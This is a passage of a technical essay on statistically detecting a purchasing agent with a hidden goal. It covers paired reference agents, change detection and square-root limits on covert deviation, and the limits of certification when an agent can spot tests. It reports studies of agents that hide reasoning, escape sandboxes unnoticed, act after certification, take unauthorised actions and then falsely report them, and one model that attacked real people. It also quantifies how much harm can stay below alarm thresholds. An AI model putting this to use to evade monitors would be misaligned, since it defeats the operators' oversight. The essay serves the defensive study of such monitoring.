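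### Running a reference agent on the same orders

The company can avoid much of this problem by also giving each order to a trusted reference agent that can't buy anything, then comparing the two agents' results. Most things that make an order unusual, such as a price rise or a badly worded request, affect both agents and so largely cancel out in the comparison.

This rescues the monitor that sees only prices. When both agents pick the same supplier, they pay the same price and the difference is zero. The diverged agent pays 2% more than the reference on 0.6 × 0.5 = 30% of near-tied orders and 2% less on 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. A faithful agent would do each on 25%. The paired prices therefore supply

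0.3 ln(0.30/0.25) + 0.2 ln(0.20/0.25) = 0.0101 nats,

about fifty times as much as prices alone, and the test needs about 630 near-tied orders instead of 31,800. The 10% variation in prices has vanished from the calculation. What remains is half the evidence in the choices themselves. The other half is lost because the reference agent also chooses at random, and running it several times on each order would recover some of that.

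Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, estimated the benefit of pairing on real benchmarks. Wang separates prediction noise, which comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Pairing reduces data noise, and averaging repeated answers reduces prediction noise. HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, shows why both matter:

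| Comparison of two models | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per question | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per question | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2 to 4 points |

Without either technique, a researcher would need roughly 8 to 30 times as many questions to detect the same differences. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so pairing alone leaves most of the noise. But these benchmarks measure correct answers, and Wang has not tested whether the pattern holds for other kinds of behaviour.

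Kaplan used pairing to look for changes in a model's character. The study retrained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on medical advice in which some of the answers were subtly harmful. It then asked them questions, such as whether they would accept more power than their task needed. It compared each model with a version that had the same amount of retraining, but on correct advice only. This controls for any changes in behaviour that retraining causes even when the data are harmless.

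Kaplan measured the noise by asking every model every question twice. On the self-interest questions, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points, even though the model had not changed. Readings of the original model on different servers also varied by up to about 3 points, which chance alone might explain. The AI classifier that scored the answers accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in a comparison, a much smaller share than in the MM-ToolSandBox test suite. Asking more questions would therefore have improved precision more than using a better classifier. Kaplan also argues that a classifier's constant biases cancel when it scores both models.

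A paired comparison can still miss a change if the test conditions hide it. Qwen was trained on a set of answers, three quarters of which were harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, it gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than the reference model, well within the noise. With reasoning off in both models, the gap was 30.4 points. An operator who turned off reasoning to save money would see a sudden change in behaviour, although the harmful training had happened earlier.

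The reference agent has to be trustworthy, and a second copy of the same model may share the hidden goal. Pairing also works less well on long tasks. Once the two agents act differently, they face different states, so their later results share less noise.

### Does the model of the environment still fit?

The company can also monitor the environment directly. *Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this. In that paper, "alignment" means how well a probabilistic model of a system predicts what the system does, and does not refer to an AI system's goals.

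At each step, their monitor uses the model and the current state to predict the next state, then scores the prediction against what happened. It reports a range for the model's average expected score, and with high probability the range contains the true value at every step, however long the monitor runs. In the purchasing example, the model might predict whether a supplier will have an item in stock or how much its price will move. A second version compares two models on the same observations. If an old model of the catalogue starts to predict worse than one fitted to recent data, the catalogue has probably changed.

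The experiments compared true models of eight simulated systems with deliberately damaged versions. When the damage was severe, with likely transitions made unlikely and vice versa, the monitor identified the true model as better after an average of 29 to 52 observations, depending on the system. With milder random errors, it took about 70 to 105 observations on five systems and reached no decision within 1,000 on the other three.

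An environment monitor helps the company interpret an alarm about outcomes. If average prices rise while the catalogue behaves as predicted, the agent's choices become the more likely cause. If the catalogue has changed, the company should still check whether the way the agent chooses among offers has changed too, because both can happen at once. The agent may also have caused the change in the catalogue, for example if its favourite supplier noticed the extra orders and raised its prices.

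## How much can an agent do while staying below the detection threshold?

The calculations so far assumed a shift of known size, such as a flag rate of 3% instead of 2%. But an agent that avoids attention might deviate only slightly, and a habit left over from training might be weak. The company therefore needs to know how much harm could occur before an alarm, whatever the size of the shift. This depends mostly on whether the company keeps monitoring the agent.

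### The square-root law

Radio engineers face a version of this problem. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) study a sender, Alice, who transmits to Bob over a noisy channel while a warden, Willie, tries to tell whether she is transmitting. They prove that in n uses of the channel, Alice can reliably send a number of bits proportional to √n while Willie does little better than guessing. If the number of bits grows faster than √n, either Willie becomes almost certain to detect her as n grows, or Bob can't read the message reliably.

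The same argument limits what a test of n orders can promise. A test that ignored the orders and guessed would have false-alarm and miss probabilities, α and β, that add up to 1. For any test at all,

α + β ≥ 1 − √(nD/2),

where D is the KL divergence per order. By the earlier approximation for a small rise in the flag rate, the square root is proportional to the size of the rise times √n. To get α + β below 0.9, the test needs at least 0.2 × √(np(1 − p)) extra flags in total, where p is the reference rate.

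| Orders | Flags expected from a faithful agent | Extra flags below which every test is close to guessing | Extra flags needed for a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 2.8 | 70 |
| 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 28 | 670 |

Chance alone makes a faithful agent's flag count vary by a standard deviation of 14 in 10,000 orders and 140 in a million. An agent can hide a small excess of flags within that variation, so with 100 times as many orders it can hide an excess ten times as large.

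*Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) proves the square-root law for channels with a finite set of symbols. These channels are closer to a stream of flagged and unflagged orders. The result requires that no mixture of the sender's signals looks exactly like silence.

The law is fairly reassuring for a company that watches for a long time. An excess of 28 flags in a million orders is a rate of about 0.003%, and the rate that can stay hidden keeps falling as the record grows. Any constant rise in the flag rate eventually becomes detectable, because the extra flags grow in proportion to the number of orders, n, while the noise grows only with √n.

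### When detection takes as long as a false alarm

Unlike Bash and colleagues' warden, who knows when a transmission would begin, a monitor in a long deployment doesn't know when the agent's goal might change. *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2025) studies this harder case. The adversary knows the monitor's false-alarm interval and picks the size of its deviation accordingly.

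Their signal is a Brownian motion, a continuous form of random walk. It has no trend before the change and drifts upwards at a rate μ afterwards, which provides μ²/2 nats of evidence per unit of time. The earlier CUSUM formulas, which leave out overshoot, are exact here because a continuous signal can't jump past a threshold.

If γ is the false-alarm interval, a diverged agent supplies γμ²/2 nats of evidence in one interval. This number alone determines how the detection delay compares with the interval:

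| Evidence in one false-alarm interval, in nats | Average delay as a share of the interval |
|---|---|
| 100 | 4% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 1 | 46% |
| 0.1 | 76% |

Ramtin and colleagues find three regimes as the false-alarm interval γ grows. If the evidence in one interval grows without limit, the delay is about (2/μ²) ln(γμ²), a shrinking share of the interval. If the evidence settles at a fixed amount, the delay is a fixed share of the interval, 56% when μ = 1/√γ. If the evidence shrinks towards zero, the delay approaches the whole interval, and the monitor does no better than one that raises alarms at random. The researchers call the adversary covert in the last two regimes, where the delay is proportional to the interval.

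### One false alarm per 1,000 orders

If the company accepts one false alarm per 1,000 orders, Lorden's formula gives an impossibly long detection delay of about 3,100 orders for the slightly diverged agent. The Wald-type approximations give about 320 orders.

As before, most of the difference comes from the threshold. Lorden's formula puts it at 6.9 nats, a level that a faithful agent would take about 510,000 orders on average to reach. A threshold of 1.49 nats is enough for an interval of 1,000 orders, and the delay is then

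(1.49 − 1 + e^(−1.49))/0.002215 = 0.714/0.002215 ≈ 320 orders.

The figure of 320 is rough, because one flag adds 0.405 nats and can carry the total well past such a low threshold.

Allowing one false alarm per 1,000 orders instead of one per 100,000 cuts the delay in detecting the slightly diverged agent from 1,900 orders to 320, but each alarm is weaker evidence of divergence. The diverged agent sets off an alarm about every 320 orders and a faithful one every 1,000, so the diverged agent does so only about three times as often. If one agent in 100 has diverged, about 3% of the alarms come from diverged agents, compared with about 35% when false alarms are limited to one per 100,000 orders. Allowing the more frequent false alarms makes sense only if somebody can investigate an alarm with little effort and find out what happened.

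### How much harm comes before the alarm

Ramtin and colleagues measure total damage in the Brownian model as the size of the deviation multiplied by the detection delay. A large deviation does a lot of harm per order but soon triggers an alarm, while a tiny one goes undetected for a long time but does little harm per order. Total damage is greatest at an intermediate size, and this maximum grows with √γ.

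For the purchasing agent, extra flags can stand in for harm. Applying the CUSUM formulas to every constant rise above 2% gives these maximums:

| Average orders between false alarms | Most extra flags before an alarm, on average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 100,000 | 34 |
| 10,000,000 | 340 |

With an interval of 100,000 orders, the slightly diverged agent causes about 19 extra flags before the alarm and the blatant one about 7, so neither is the worst case. A company that wants 100 times fewer false alarms must accept up to ten times as much harm. If a bad order costs it £50 on average, 34 of them cost £1,700, which the company may accept in return for fewer false alarms.

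The table assumes that the company knows the size of the rise and the reference rate. The mixtures showed that not knowing the size is a minor problem, but an uncertain reference rate is more serious. The rise behind the figure of 34 is only about 0.15 percentage points, and estimating a 2% rate with a standard error of even 0.05 points takes about 78,000 faithful orders. If the company overestimates the reference rate by more than the rise, CUSUM treats the diverged agent as faithful, and the harm grows for as long as the agent runs.

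The theory also assumes that the deviation stays constant after the change. The results in the table are therefore not guaranteed to hold for an agent whose behaviour keeps varying, but a different monitor, described below, has a guarantee that covers that case.

The assumption that the adversary knows the monitor's settings matters less. An agent that didn't know the false-alarm interval would usually do less harm, because it wouldn't know which size of deviation is most harmful. But the company shouldn't count on this, because an accidental bias could happen to be close to that size.

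The square root depends on harm being proportional to the deviation. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) set the harm per observation to D^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1, and show that the maximum total grows as γ^(1 − ρ). Since D grows with the square of the deviation, proportional harm means ρ = 1/2 and gives √γ. If even a slight deviation does nearly as much harm as a big one, ρ is close to zero and the total is almost proportional to γ. If harm grew with the square of the deviation, the same delay formulas imply that the total would grow only as ln γ.

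### What happens if the monitor stops watching

In many assessments, an evaluator watches the agent until the evidence is good enough, certifies the agent, and stops monitoring. Singh proves a limit on what any such procedure can guarantee about a system that behaves exactly like a faithful one until certification, can tell when certification has happened, and then changes its behaviour.

Before certification, the evaluator sees the same distribution of observations from both systems, so it certifies them equally often. Let c be the probability that it certifies a faithful system, p the rate of harmful events in a faithful system and v their rate after the change. Over H further episodes that nobody inspects, the expected excess is

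H × (v − p) × c.

If the company certifies 95% of faithful agents and the flag rate then rises from 2% to 10%, the next 10,000 orders contain an average of 10,000 × 0.08 × 0.95 = 760 extra flags, and the next million contain 76,000. A stricter test lowers these numbers only by certifying fewer faithful agents. Delaying the certificate doesn't help if it still authorises the same number of unwatched orders. The test's error rates are still correct, but only for behaviour during the test.

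Singh's adversary is an outside controller that interferes with an agent, for instance by planting instructions in its tool outputs. The experiments therefore don't show that agents do this because of their own hidden goals. But the proof uses only what the evaluator can see, so it covers both cases.

In one experiment, a simulated banking agent passed 48 assessments. Singh then continued each one twice with the same four tasks, once with interference and once without. There were 96 security violations in the 192 tasks with interference, and none in the 191 completed tasks without it.

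Keeping the moment of certification secret may not solve the problem. In another experiment, a language model decided when to interfere, guided only by a noisy hint before each task about whether the assessment was still running. On average, it put the probability that certification had passed at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. When the hints were random, the figures were 14% and 49%. Violations rose from 1.41 to 2.07 per deployment of eight tasks. That increase is less certain than the change in the model's beliefs because some outcomes were missing. Counting them in the least favourable way reduces the difference to 0.28, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

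### Tests that look exactly like real work

In *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use a simple game to analyse an agent that cannot tell tests from real use. A developer runs a coding assistant on 1,000 tests and releases it for 10,000 uses only if it never inserts a security vulnerability in them. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned.

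If a misaligned assistant had a fixed 1% chance of inserting a vulnerability in each task, a clean record would reduce the odds of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant has no reason to keep to 1%. If it can recognise tests and cares only about what happens after release, a clean record gives no evidence about whether it is misaligned.

When tests and real tasks look identical, the assistant must use the same probability of misbehaving, x, in both. Suppose it gains nothing from release unless it misbehaves. Its expected number of vulnerabilities after release is then

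(1 − x)^1,000 × 10,000x,

which is largest when x is about 1 in 1,000. The developer catches such an assistant 63% of the time. The other 37% of the time it passes, and then inserts about ten vulnerabilities in 10,000 uses. A clean record therefore reduces the probability of misalignment only from 50% to about 27%.

More tests would reduce the harm but not the chance of passing. With 10,000 tests, the worst-case assistant misbehaves about once in 10,000 tasks. It still passes 37% of the time, but introduces an average of one vulnerability after release instead of ten.

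The 37% figure depends heavily on what the assistant values. If it values a task done faithfully after release even a thousandth as much as a vulnerability, its best choice in this game is never to misbehave, because the risk of missing 10,000 uses outweighs the gain. Nobody knows what real systems value nearly this precisely, so the model is more useful for showing which assumptions matter than for predicting a pass rate.

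Kovařík and colleagues also consider tests that are only partly realistic. If some real tasks contain information that could never appear in a test, an assistant might misbehave only on those tasks. Testing can then be entirely uninformative, no matter how many tests the evaluator runs. The evaluator also has to recognise misbehaviour, because harm that looks like good work or an honest mistake can pass any number of tests.

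A company might respond by mixing hidden checks into the agent's real work. *Covert Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (Lo and Bloch, 2026) shows that a square-root law limits such checks too. In the paper's model, a monitor can observe a change only by actively probing, while an adversary watches for probes. Without probes, the monitor has to rely on prior probabilities of when a change will happen, and its delay grows in proportion to L, the logarithm of 1 over the permitted false-alarm probability. Probes that stay hidden shorten the delay by an amount proportional only to √L, so they remove a smaller fraction of the delay as the company demands fewer false alarms.

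### What continued monitoring can promise

Singh shows that the excess grows much more slowly if the company keeps watching the agent and can permanently stop it. The monitor is a mixture of the kind described earlier. For a deployment of H episodes, it averages the likelihood ratios for H event rates spaced evenly between the reference rate p₀ and 100%. The company stops the agent when this average reaches 1/α. Because the average is an e-process, the chance of ever stopping a faithful agent is at most α.

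The mixture also limits the harm. Until the alarm, the average is below 1/α, so none of the H ratios can exceed H/α. If there had been many more events than the reference rate predicts, the ratio for the rate closest to the observed one would already have passed that level. For H of at least 8, Singh derives

events − p₀ × episodes ≤ √(½H(ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀))) + 1.

Apart from the logarithm, the limit grows with √H. It holds for every possible record, so it applies even if the deviation varies or the agent can see the monitor's running total.

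For the purchasing agent, with p₀ = 2% and α = 5%, the formula gives a limit of 351 extra flags in 10,000 orders. This limit is loose when events are rare, and repeating the proof with the exact KL divergence lowers it to 74.

| Orders after certification | Average extra flags without monitoring, at a 10% flag rate | Most extra flags with the mixture monitor, at any flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 760 | 74 |
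| 1,000,000 | 76,000 | about 820 |

The right-hand column counts flags above the 2% reference. If the faithful agent's true rate is 1.5%, a diverged agent can add half a percentage point without exceeding the reference. That is 50 more flags in 10,000 orders, but 5,000 in a million, far more than the 820. In a long deployment, an accurate reference rate can matter more than the choice of test.

A monitor designed for a single diverged rate lacks this protection. If one designed only for the blatant agent keeps a single running total without resets, a steady 4% flag rate lowers that total on average. The monitor may then never raise an alarm, and the excess can grow in proportion to the number of orders. Singh calculated the worst case for the robot simulation with a reference rate of 22.5%. Over 100 episodes, the mixture allowed at most 13.7 excess events on average, while a monitor designed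 for a rate of 88% allowed up to 35.2.

Singh also tested both monitors live on the banking agent, with 48 runs of up to 24 tasks under each condition. The language model that controlled the interference had access to the monitor's exact rule and, before every task, its current total.

| | Violations per run | Runs stopped | Tasks completed or attempted per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 12.00 | 0 of 48 | 24.00 |
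| Monitor designed for a 50% violation rate | 4.71 | 38 of 48 | 16.69 |
| Mixture monitor | 3.81 | 45 of 48 | 12.21 |

Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 further runs without interference. The mixture monitor cut violations by 68%, but it also halved the amount of work. At the unmonitored rate of one violation per two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations, so roughly 70% of the reduction came from stopping early. The rest came from the controller interfering in a smaller share of tasks, 68% under the mixture monitor compared with 99% without a monitor.

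The controller also played imperfectly. Singh calculates that the best possible strategy would have averaged 5.62 violations against the mixture, so a company should plan for that number instead of 3.81.

### When one act does all the harm

All of these limits apply to the total of many small harms. They provide little reassurance if a single payment can empty the company's account, because that payment could be one of the 34 bad orders that occur, on average, before an alarm.

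A statistical monitor may be unable to stop an agent after a single violation. In the live test, every alarm took at least two. With its 5% reference rate, the mixture needed a likelihood ratio of 20 to stop the agent, but a violation on the first task gives a ratio of only about 10.5, and a first violation after several clean tasks gives less. The mixture also prevents few violations in short deployments. When Singh replayed recordings of four tasks with interference, it would have prevented only 0.44 of an average of 2.00 violations.

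If a faithful agent would never make the payment, making it once proves that the agent is unfaithful, but by then the money is gone. Singh concludes that preventing an irreversible first violation requires a trusted constraint on the action itself. For the purchasing agent, this could be a payment system outside the agent's control that blocks payments to accounts the company hasn't approved.

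## What evidence reveals a hidden goal sooner?

An order gives a monitor no evidence if both goals lead to the same choice. When the favoured supplier has the best chairs at the best price, a faithful agent and a diverged one both buy them. Detection can't begin until the goals lead to different choices, so a company can speed it up by making that happen earlier or more often.

### How long two goals can look alike

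In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) proposed a measure of how long an agent's goal can stay hidden, called worst-case distinctiveness. It is the largest number of steps an agent can take towards one goal while every step also fits another goal. They assume that the observer sees every action, that each action always has the same effect, and that the agent takes an optimal route to its goal.

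In the grid below, an agent starts at S and heads for either A or B. It can move one square up, left or right.

| A | · | · | · | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | · | · | · |
| · | · | ■ | · | · |
| · | · | S | · | · |

With every square open, both goals are six moves away, four up and two sideways. Moving up fits both goals, so the agent can make four moves before it has to turn toward one of them, and the worst-case distinctiveness is 4. If a designer blocks the square marked ■, the agent has to turn left or right on its first move. Both goals are still six moves away, but the worst-case distinctiveness drops to 0. Blocking the square one row higher instead would make it 1. Keren and colleagues search for actions to remove so that an observer can identify the agent's goal earlier, without any goal taking more moves to reach.

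The benefit disappears if the agent will take a longer route. Suppose its operator sends it to A, but its hidden goal is B and it will accept a route two moves longer than the shortest. It can step left, climb four squares and then turn right, reaching B in eight moves. The first five moves are also part of a shortest route to A, so the agent doesn't reveal its hidden goal until the sixth, with or without the block. A limit of six moves would prevent this detour.

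A company could redesign a long purchasing task in a similar way by having the agent name a shortlist before it starts to negotiate. Which suppliers the agent picks may depend on its goal, so the shortlist could provide some evidence of that goal at the start of the task instead of the end. It would not be proof, because the agent's choices are partly random.

### Choosing the next order

The company can also choose which orders to study. Chernoff (1959), in *Sequential Design of Experiments*, worked out how to do this. After each observation, the experimenter finds the hypothesis that best fits the record, then picks the next experiment to give the most evidence against its rivals if that hypothesis is true. When there are several rivals, the one that is hardest to rule out determines how long the test takes. The experimenter therefore looks for the mix of experiments that maximises

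min over rivals j of Σₑ λₑ Dₑ(i, j),

where i is the leading hypothesis, λₑ is the share of experiments of type e, and Dₑ(i, j) is the KL divergence between the two hypotheses' predictions for that type. If D* is the maximum, the test needs about ln(1/α)/D* observations on average when the error probability α is very small. No other procedure does better in that limit.

Suppose suppliers X, Y and Z often make equally good offers. The company suspects that the agent favours X, or Y, or both of them over Z. A favoured supplier wins 60% of tied orders against an unfavoured one. If the agent is in fact faithful, a tied order supplies this much evidence against each suspicion, in nats:

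| Tied order between | Agent favours only X | Agent favours only Y | Agent favours both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 0.0204 | 0.0204 | 0 |
| X and Z | 0.0204 | 0 | 0.0204 |
| Y and Z | 0 | 0.0204 | 0.0204 |

No single type of order can rule out all three suspicions. While the agent looks faithful, the best mix is a third of each type, which gives 0.0136 nats per order against each suspicion. If the record begins to suggest that the agent favours only X, the company should drop the orders between Y and Z, because such an agent would split them evenly, and each remaining order then gives 0.0201 nats. With the error rates used earlier, a verdict takes about 316 of these orders, compared with 474 for the even mix and about 1,600 for an ordinary stream in which one order in five is nearly tied. Chernoff's result is of little use for the first few dozen orders, when the leading hypothesis is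 often wrong.

### If the agent recognises a test

The company could invent tied orders, but the agent might recognise some and behave faithfully on those. If it recognises a share r, the shift in its choices shrinks to 1 − r of its full size, and the evidence from each order shrinks to roughly (1 − r)² of its full size. An agent that recognises half the invented orders picks its favourite in 55% of all of them instead of 60%, so the test needs about 1,270 orders instead of 316. If it recognises 90%, the test needs about 31,800.

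Selecting real orders avoids this problem. The company can sort incoming requests, give the agent the ones with close offers and let its staff place the rest. It should also give the agent some ordinary orders, since a series of only close offers might look like a test.

Recent models often think about whether they are in a test. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on research by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of episodes in one pre-release test. This figure is not a value for r, because a model can consider the question without answering it correctly.

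A model can also mistake reality for a test. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model reasoned that the situation was simulated. For the purchasing company, favouritism on an invented order is therefore still evidence of a hidden goal, while good behaviour on one is weaker evidence against it.

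### Outcomes, actions, reasoning and activations

A monitor can look for the favouritism at several points in an order.

| Evidence | When it becomes available | Why it may not show the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes, such as the price paid | After the order | Prices vary for many other reasons |
| Actions, such as the choice of supplier | When the agent acts | Both goals may call for the same action |
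| Written reasoning | Usually before the action | The agent may leave out its real reason |
| Internal activations | While the model is still processing text | Nobody may know which pattern to look for |

Adding a model's written reasoning to a record of its actions can't reduce the available evidence, by the data-processing inequality, though a monitor may use that evidence badly. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that read the reasoning outperform, in practical settings, those that see only actions, and that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor. It also warns that changes in training or scale could weaken this advantage.

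### No monitor can see a difference before it exists

In *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) compared these kinds of evidence within single episodes. They gave four open-weight models simulated office tasks, each in two versions that differed in one fact. In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill below $5,000, and stopping one group of servers would do that. In the unauthorised version, the agent finds a status line showing that another team has reserved the servers and that nobody may stop them. After reading the decisive fact, agents still took an unauthorised action in 2% to 13% of episodes, depending on the model.

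Before that fact appears, no monitor can tell the two versions apart. Let C be everything the agent has read and written so far. The task, the tools and the random sampling are the same in both versions, so

P(C | unauthorised version) = P(C | authorised version).

The agent's activations depend only on C, and so does any score that a monitor calculates from the agent's text, actions or activations. Each score therefore has the same distribution in both versions, so the KL divergence is zero. Fayyazi and colleagues call this the observability bound.

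Accuracy was measured as the probability that a monitor scores a violation higher than a comparison case (AUROC), so guessing gives 0.5. For violations that agents committed before seeing the decisive fact, the measured AUROC was 0.48 to 0.51, as the bound predicts.

The bound compares one agent in two situations, but two agents with different goals are different models or have different instructions. The worst-case distinctiveness of a task limits only monitors of behaviour. The agents' activations may differ even while their actions match, so a monitor of activations could, in principle, detect a hidden goal before it affects any choice. To do this, the company would need to know what the goal looks like inside the model.

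### How early activations gave a warning

Fayyazi and colleagues trained a simple readout, a weighted sum of activations, to predict violations. They compared it with a classifier trained on the text available at the same moment.

| Moment | AUROC from activations | AUROC from text |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the decisive fact | 0.580 | 0.546 |
| Two actions before the violation | 0.660 | 0.714 |
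| One action before the violation | 0.756 | 0.778 |
| After the plan, just before the action | 0.941 | 0.934 |

The rows cover different sets of episodes because some agents violated their instructions too soon to appear in the middle two rows. Just after the decisive fact, activations scored higher than text, but their score of 0.580 is too close to guessing to support many interventions. Text did as well as activations once the agent had written its plan. At the final moment, a language model with no special training scored 0.944 by reading the reasoning.

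The readout's clearer advantage was speed. It took 32 to 97 milliseconds per action, whereas the language-model monitor took 33 seconds. A company could apply the readout to every action and send only the flagged ones to a slower monitor or a person.

At its chosen threshold, the readout flagged 84% to 98% of violations, depending on the model. It also flagged 7% to 14% of cases in which the agent took the same critical action with authorisation. A flag is therefore between 6 and 14 times as likely for a violation as for an authorised action, which makes it much stronger evidence than a flagged purchase, where the ratio is 1.5.

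This evidence is still weaker when violations are rare. Suppose 5% of an agent's critical actions are violations, and the readout flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. The overall flag rate is then 14%, compared with 10% for a faithful agent, and each critical action supplies 0.0080 nats of evidence. The SPRT would take about 795 critical actions to reach a verdict. Investigating individual flags would probably be quicker, because about a third of them would be real violations.

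When the researchers altered Gemma 4's activations for a single flagged turn, 70% of the violations they prevented on that turn happened within the next six turns. Checking every action reduced the share of unauthorised episodes with a violation from 68% to 15%.

### When the agent has a reason to hide

The same study examined whether agents then gave false reports of what they had done. Some agents acted, asked for permission as if the action were still pending, and reported after a refusal that they had been unable to proceed. Among 1,081 violations by agents that had seen the decisive fact, 70% of those followed by a late request for permission led to a false report, compared with 8% of the rest. A monitor that relied on the report would miss this, but one that read the action log could see that the request came after the action.

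In other episodes, the researchers warned agents that a monitor would flag any reasoning about permissions, and told them to keep to technical steps. Activations then predicted false reports with an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.65 for the language model that read the reasoning. Without this pressure, the trained text classifier did better than activations, at 0.76 against 0.67. The case for reading activations is therefore strongest when an agent tries to keep something out of its text.

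According to Fayyazi and colleagues, the readout detects the agent's belief that an action is unauthorised. In another test, attackers planted instructions signed with the user's name. The agents took them as genuine, and the original readout missed the attacks. It detected them only after the researchers recalibrated it on 29 tasks. Such a readout might also miss a purchasing agent that favours one supplier without believing that this is wrong. The study did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout, and other researchers have shown that models can learn to evade monitors of this kind.

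### Watching the whole distribution of actions

Many monitors count prohibited events, such as payments to unapproved accounts. But a hidden goal may first change how often an agent takes different permitted actions. For example, an agent that secretly favours one supplier might raise that supplier's share of orders from 20% to 30%. A monitor that compares how often the agent takes each action with how often it is expected to can respond to this change before any prohibited event occurs.

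De la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero, at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose this approach for finance. In a simulation in their paper *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a monitor of this kind raised an alarm earlier than one that watched for prohibited outcomes. They stress that they deliberately constructed the simulated two-stage drift, and they make no claim about effectiveness in real use. The simulation shows that an earlier warning is possible, but not how often real drift would allow one. An agent that went straight to a prohibited payment would trigger the monitor for prohibited outcomes first.

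Their paper also proposes a statistic for the comparison:

M₂ = 1 − D_JS(observed, expected)/ln 2.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence, D_JS, is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. M₂ is 1 when the distributions match and 0 when they do not overlap. If the favourite supplier's share of orders rises from 20% to 30% and the other suppliers lose orders in proportion, M₂ falls only to 0.990.

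How easily a monitor can detect such a small drop depends on how finely it divides the actions. If it only distinguishes the favoured supplier from the rest, chance variation in M₂ has a standard deviation of about 0.001 across batches of 250 orders, so a drop of 0.01 is easy to detect. If it tracks fifty suppliers separately, the standard deviation is about 0.007, and one batch is not enough to detect the drop reliably. Tracking every supplier can reveal changes that nobody predicted, but the monitor needs more data to detect any particular change.

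A monitor must look across many decisions or agents when the evidence exists only in the aggregate. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues give the example of two equally creditworthy groups, one of which has shorter credit histories. Each scoring system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, then treats applicants with equal scores equally. Every decision passes a check on that rule, yet the group with shorter histories gets fewer approvals. Similarly, several purchasing agents could each stay within their order limit for a supplier but together send that supplier far too many orders.

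### Evidence that is becoming harder to obtain

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the typical monitoring setup, in which one frontier AI agent reviews another's actions and reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

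One of these properties is a model's need to write down its reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that GPT-6 Astra, without any written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit was about 6 minutes for the models AISI had tested before. Choosing between two office suppliers probably takes much less thought than even a 6-minute problem, so a purchasing agent may be able to favour one supplier without writing anything about it.

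Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only by explicitly instructing models to do it, and its findings don't show how often they do it in normal use.

Actions can also be hard to interpret. AISI asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The newest model AISI tested, code-named DERWENT, did so in 32% of its attempts.

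The 45% figure excludes the 64% of episodes in which Claude Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so the model escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all episodes. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards turned off. The figure also combines two skills, since an attempt counts as a success only if the model both escapes and avoids the alarm. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

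Developers report similar trends. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI found that agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was watching. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that base models that predict text better can do more reasoning without writing it down, as can models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

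AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to conceal or requires long reasoning. A mild preference for one supplier isn't hard to conceal and doesn't require long reasoning, so the company would have to find it in the pattern of the agent's choices.

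## How fast have monitors reacted in experiments?

Researchers have measured how quickly monitors react when language models start to make things up and when agents go wrong partway through a task. The delays they measured mean little without each monitor's detection rate and false alarm rate.

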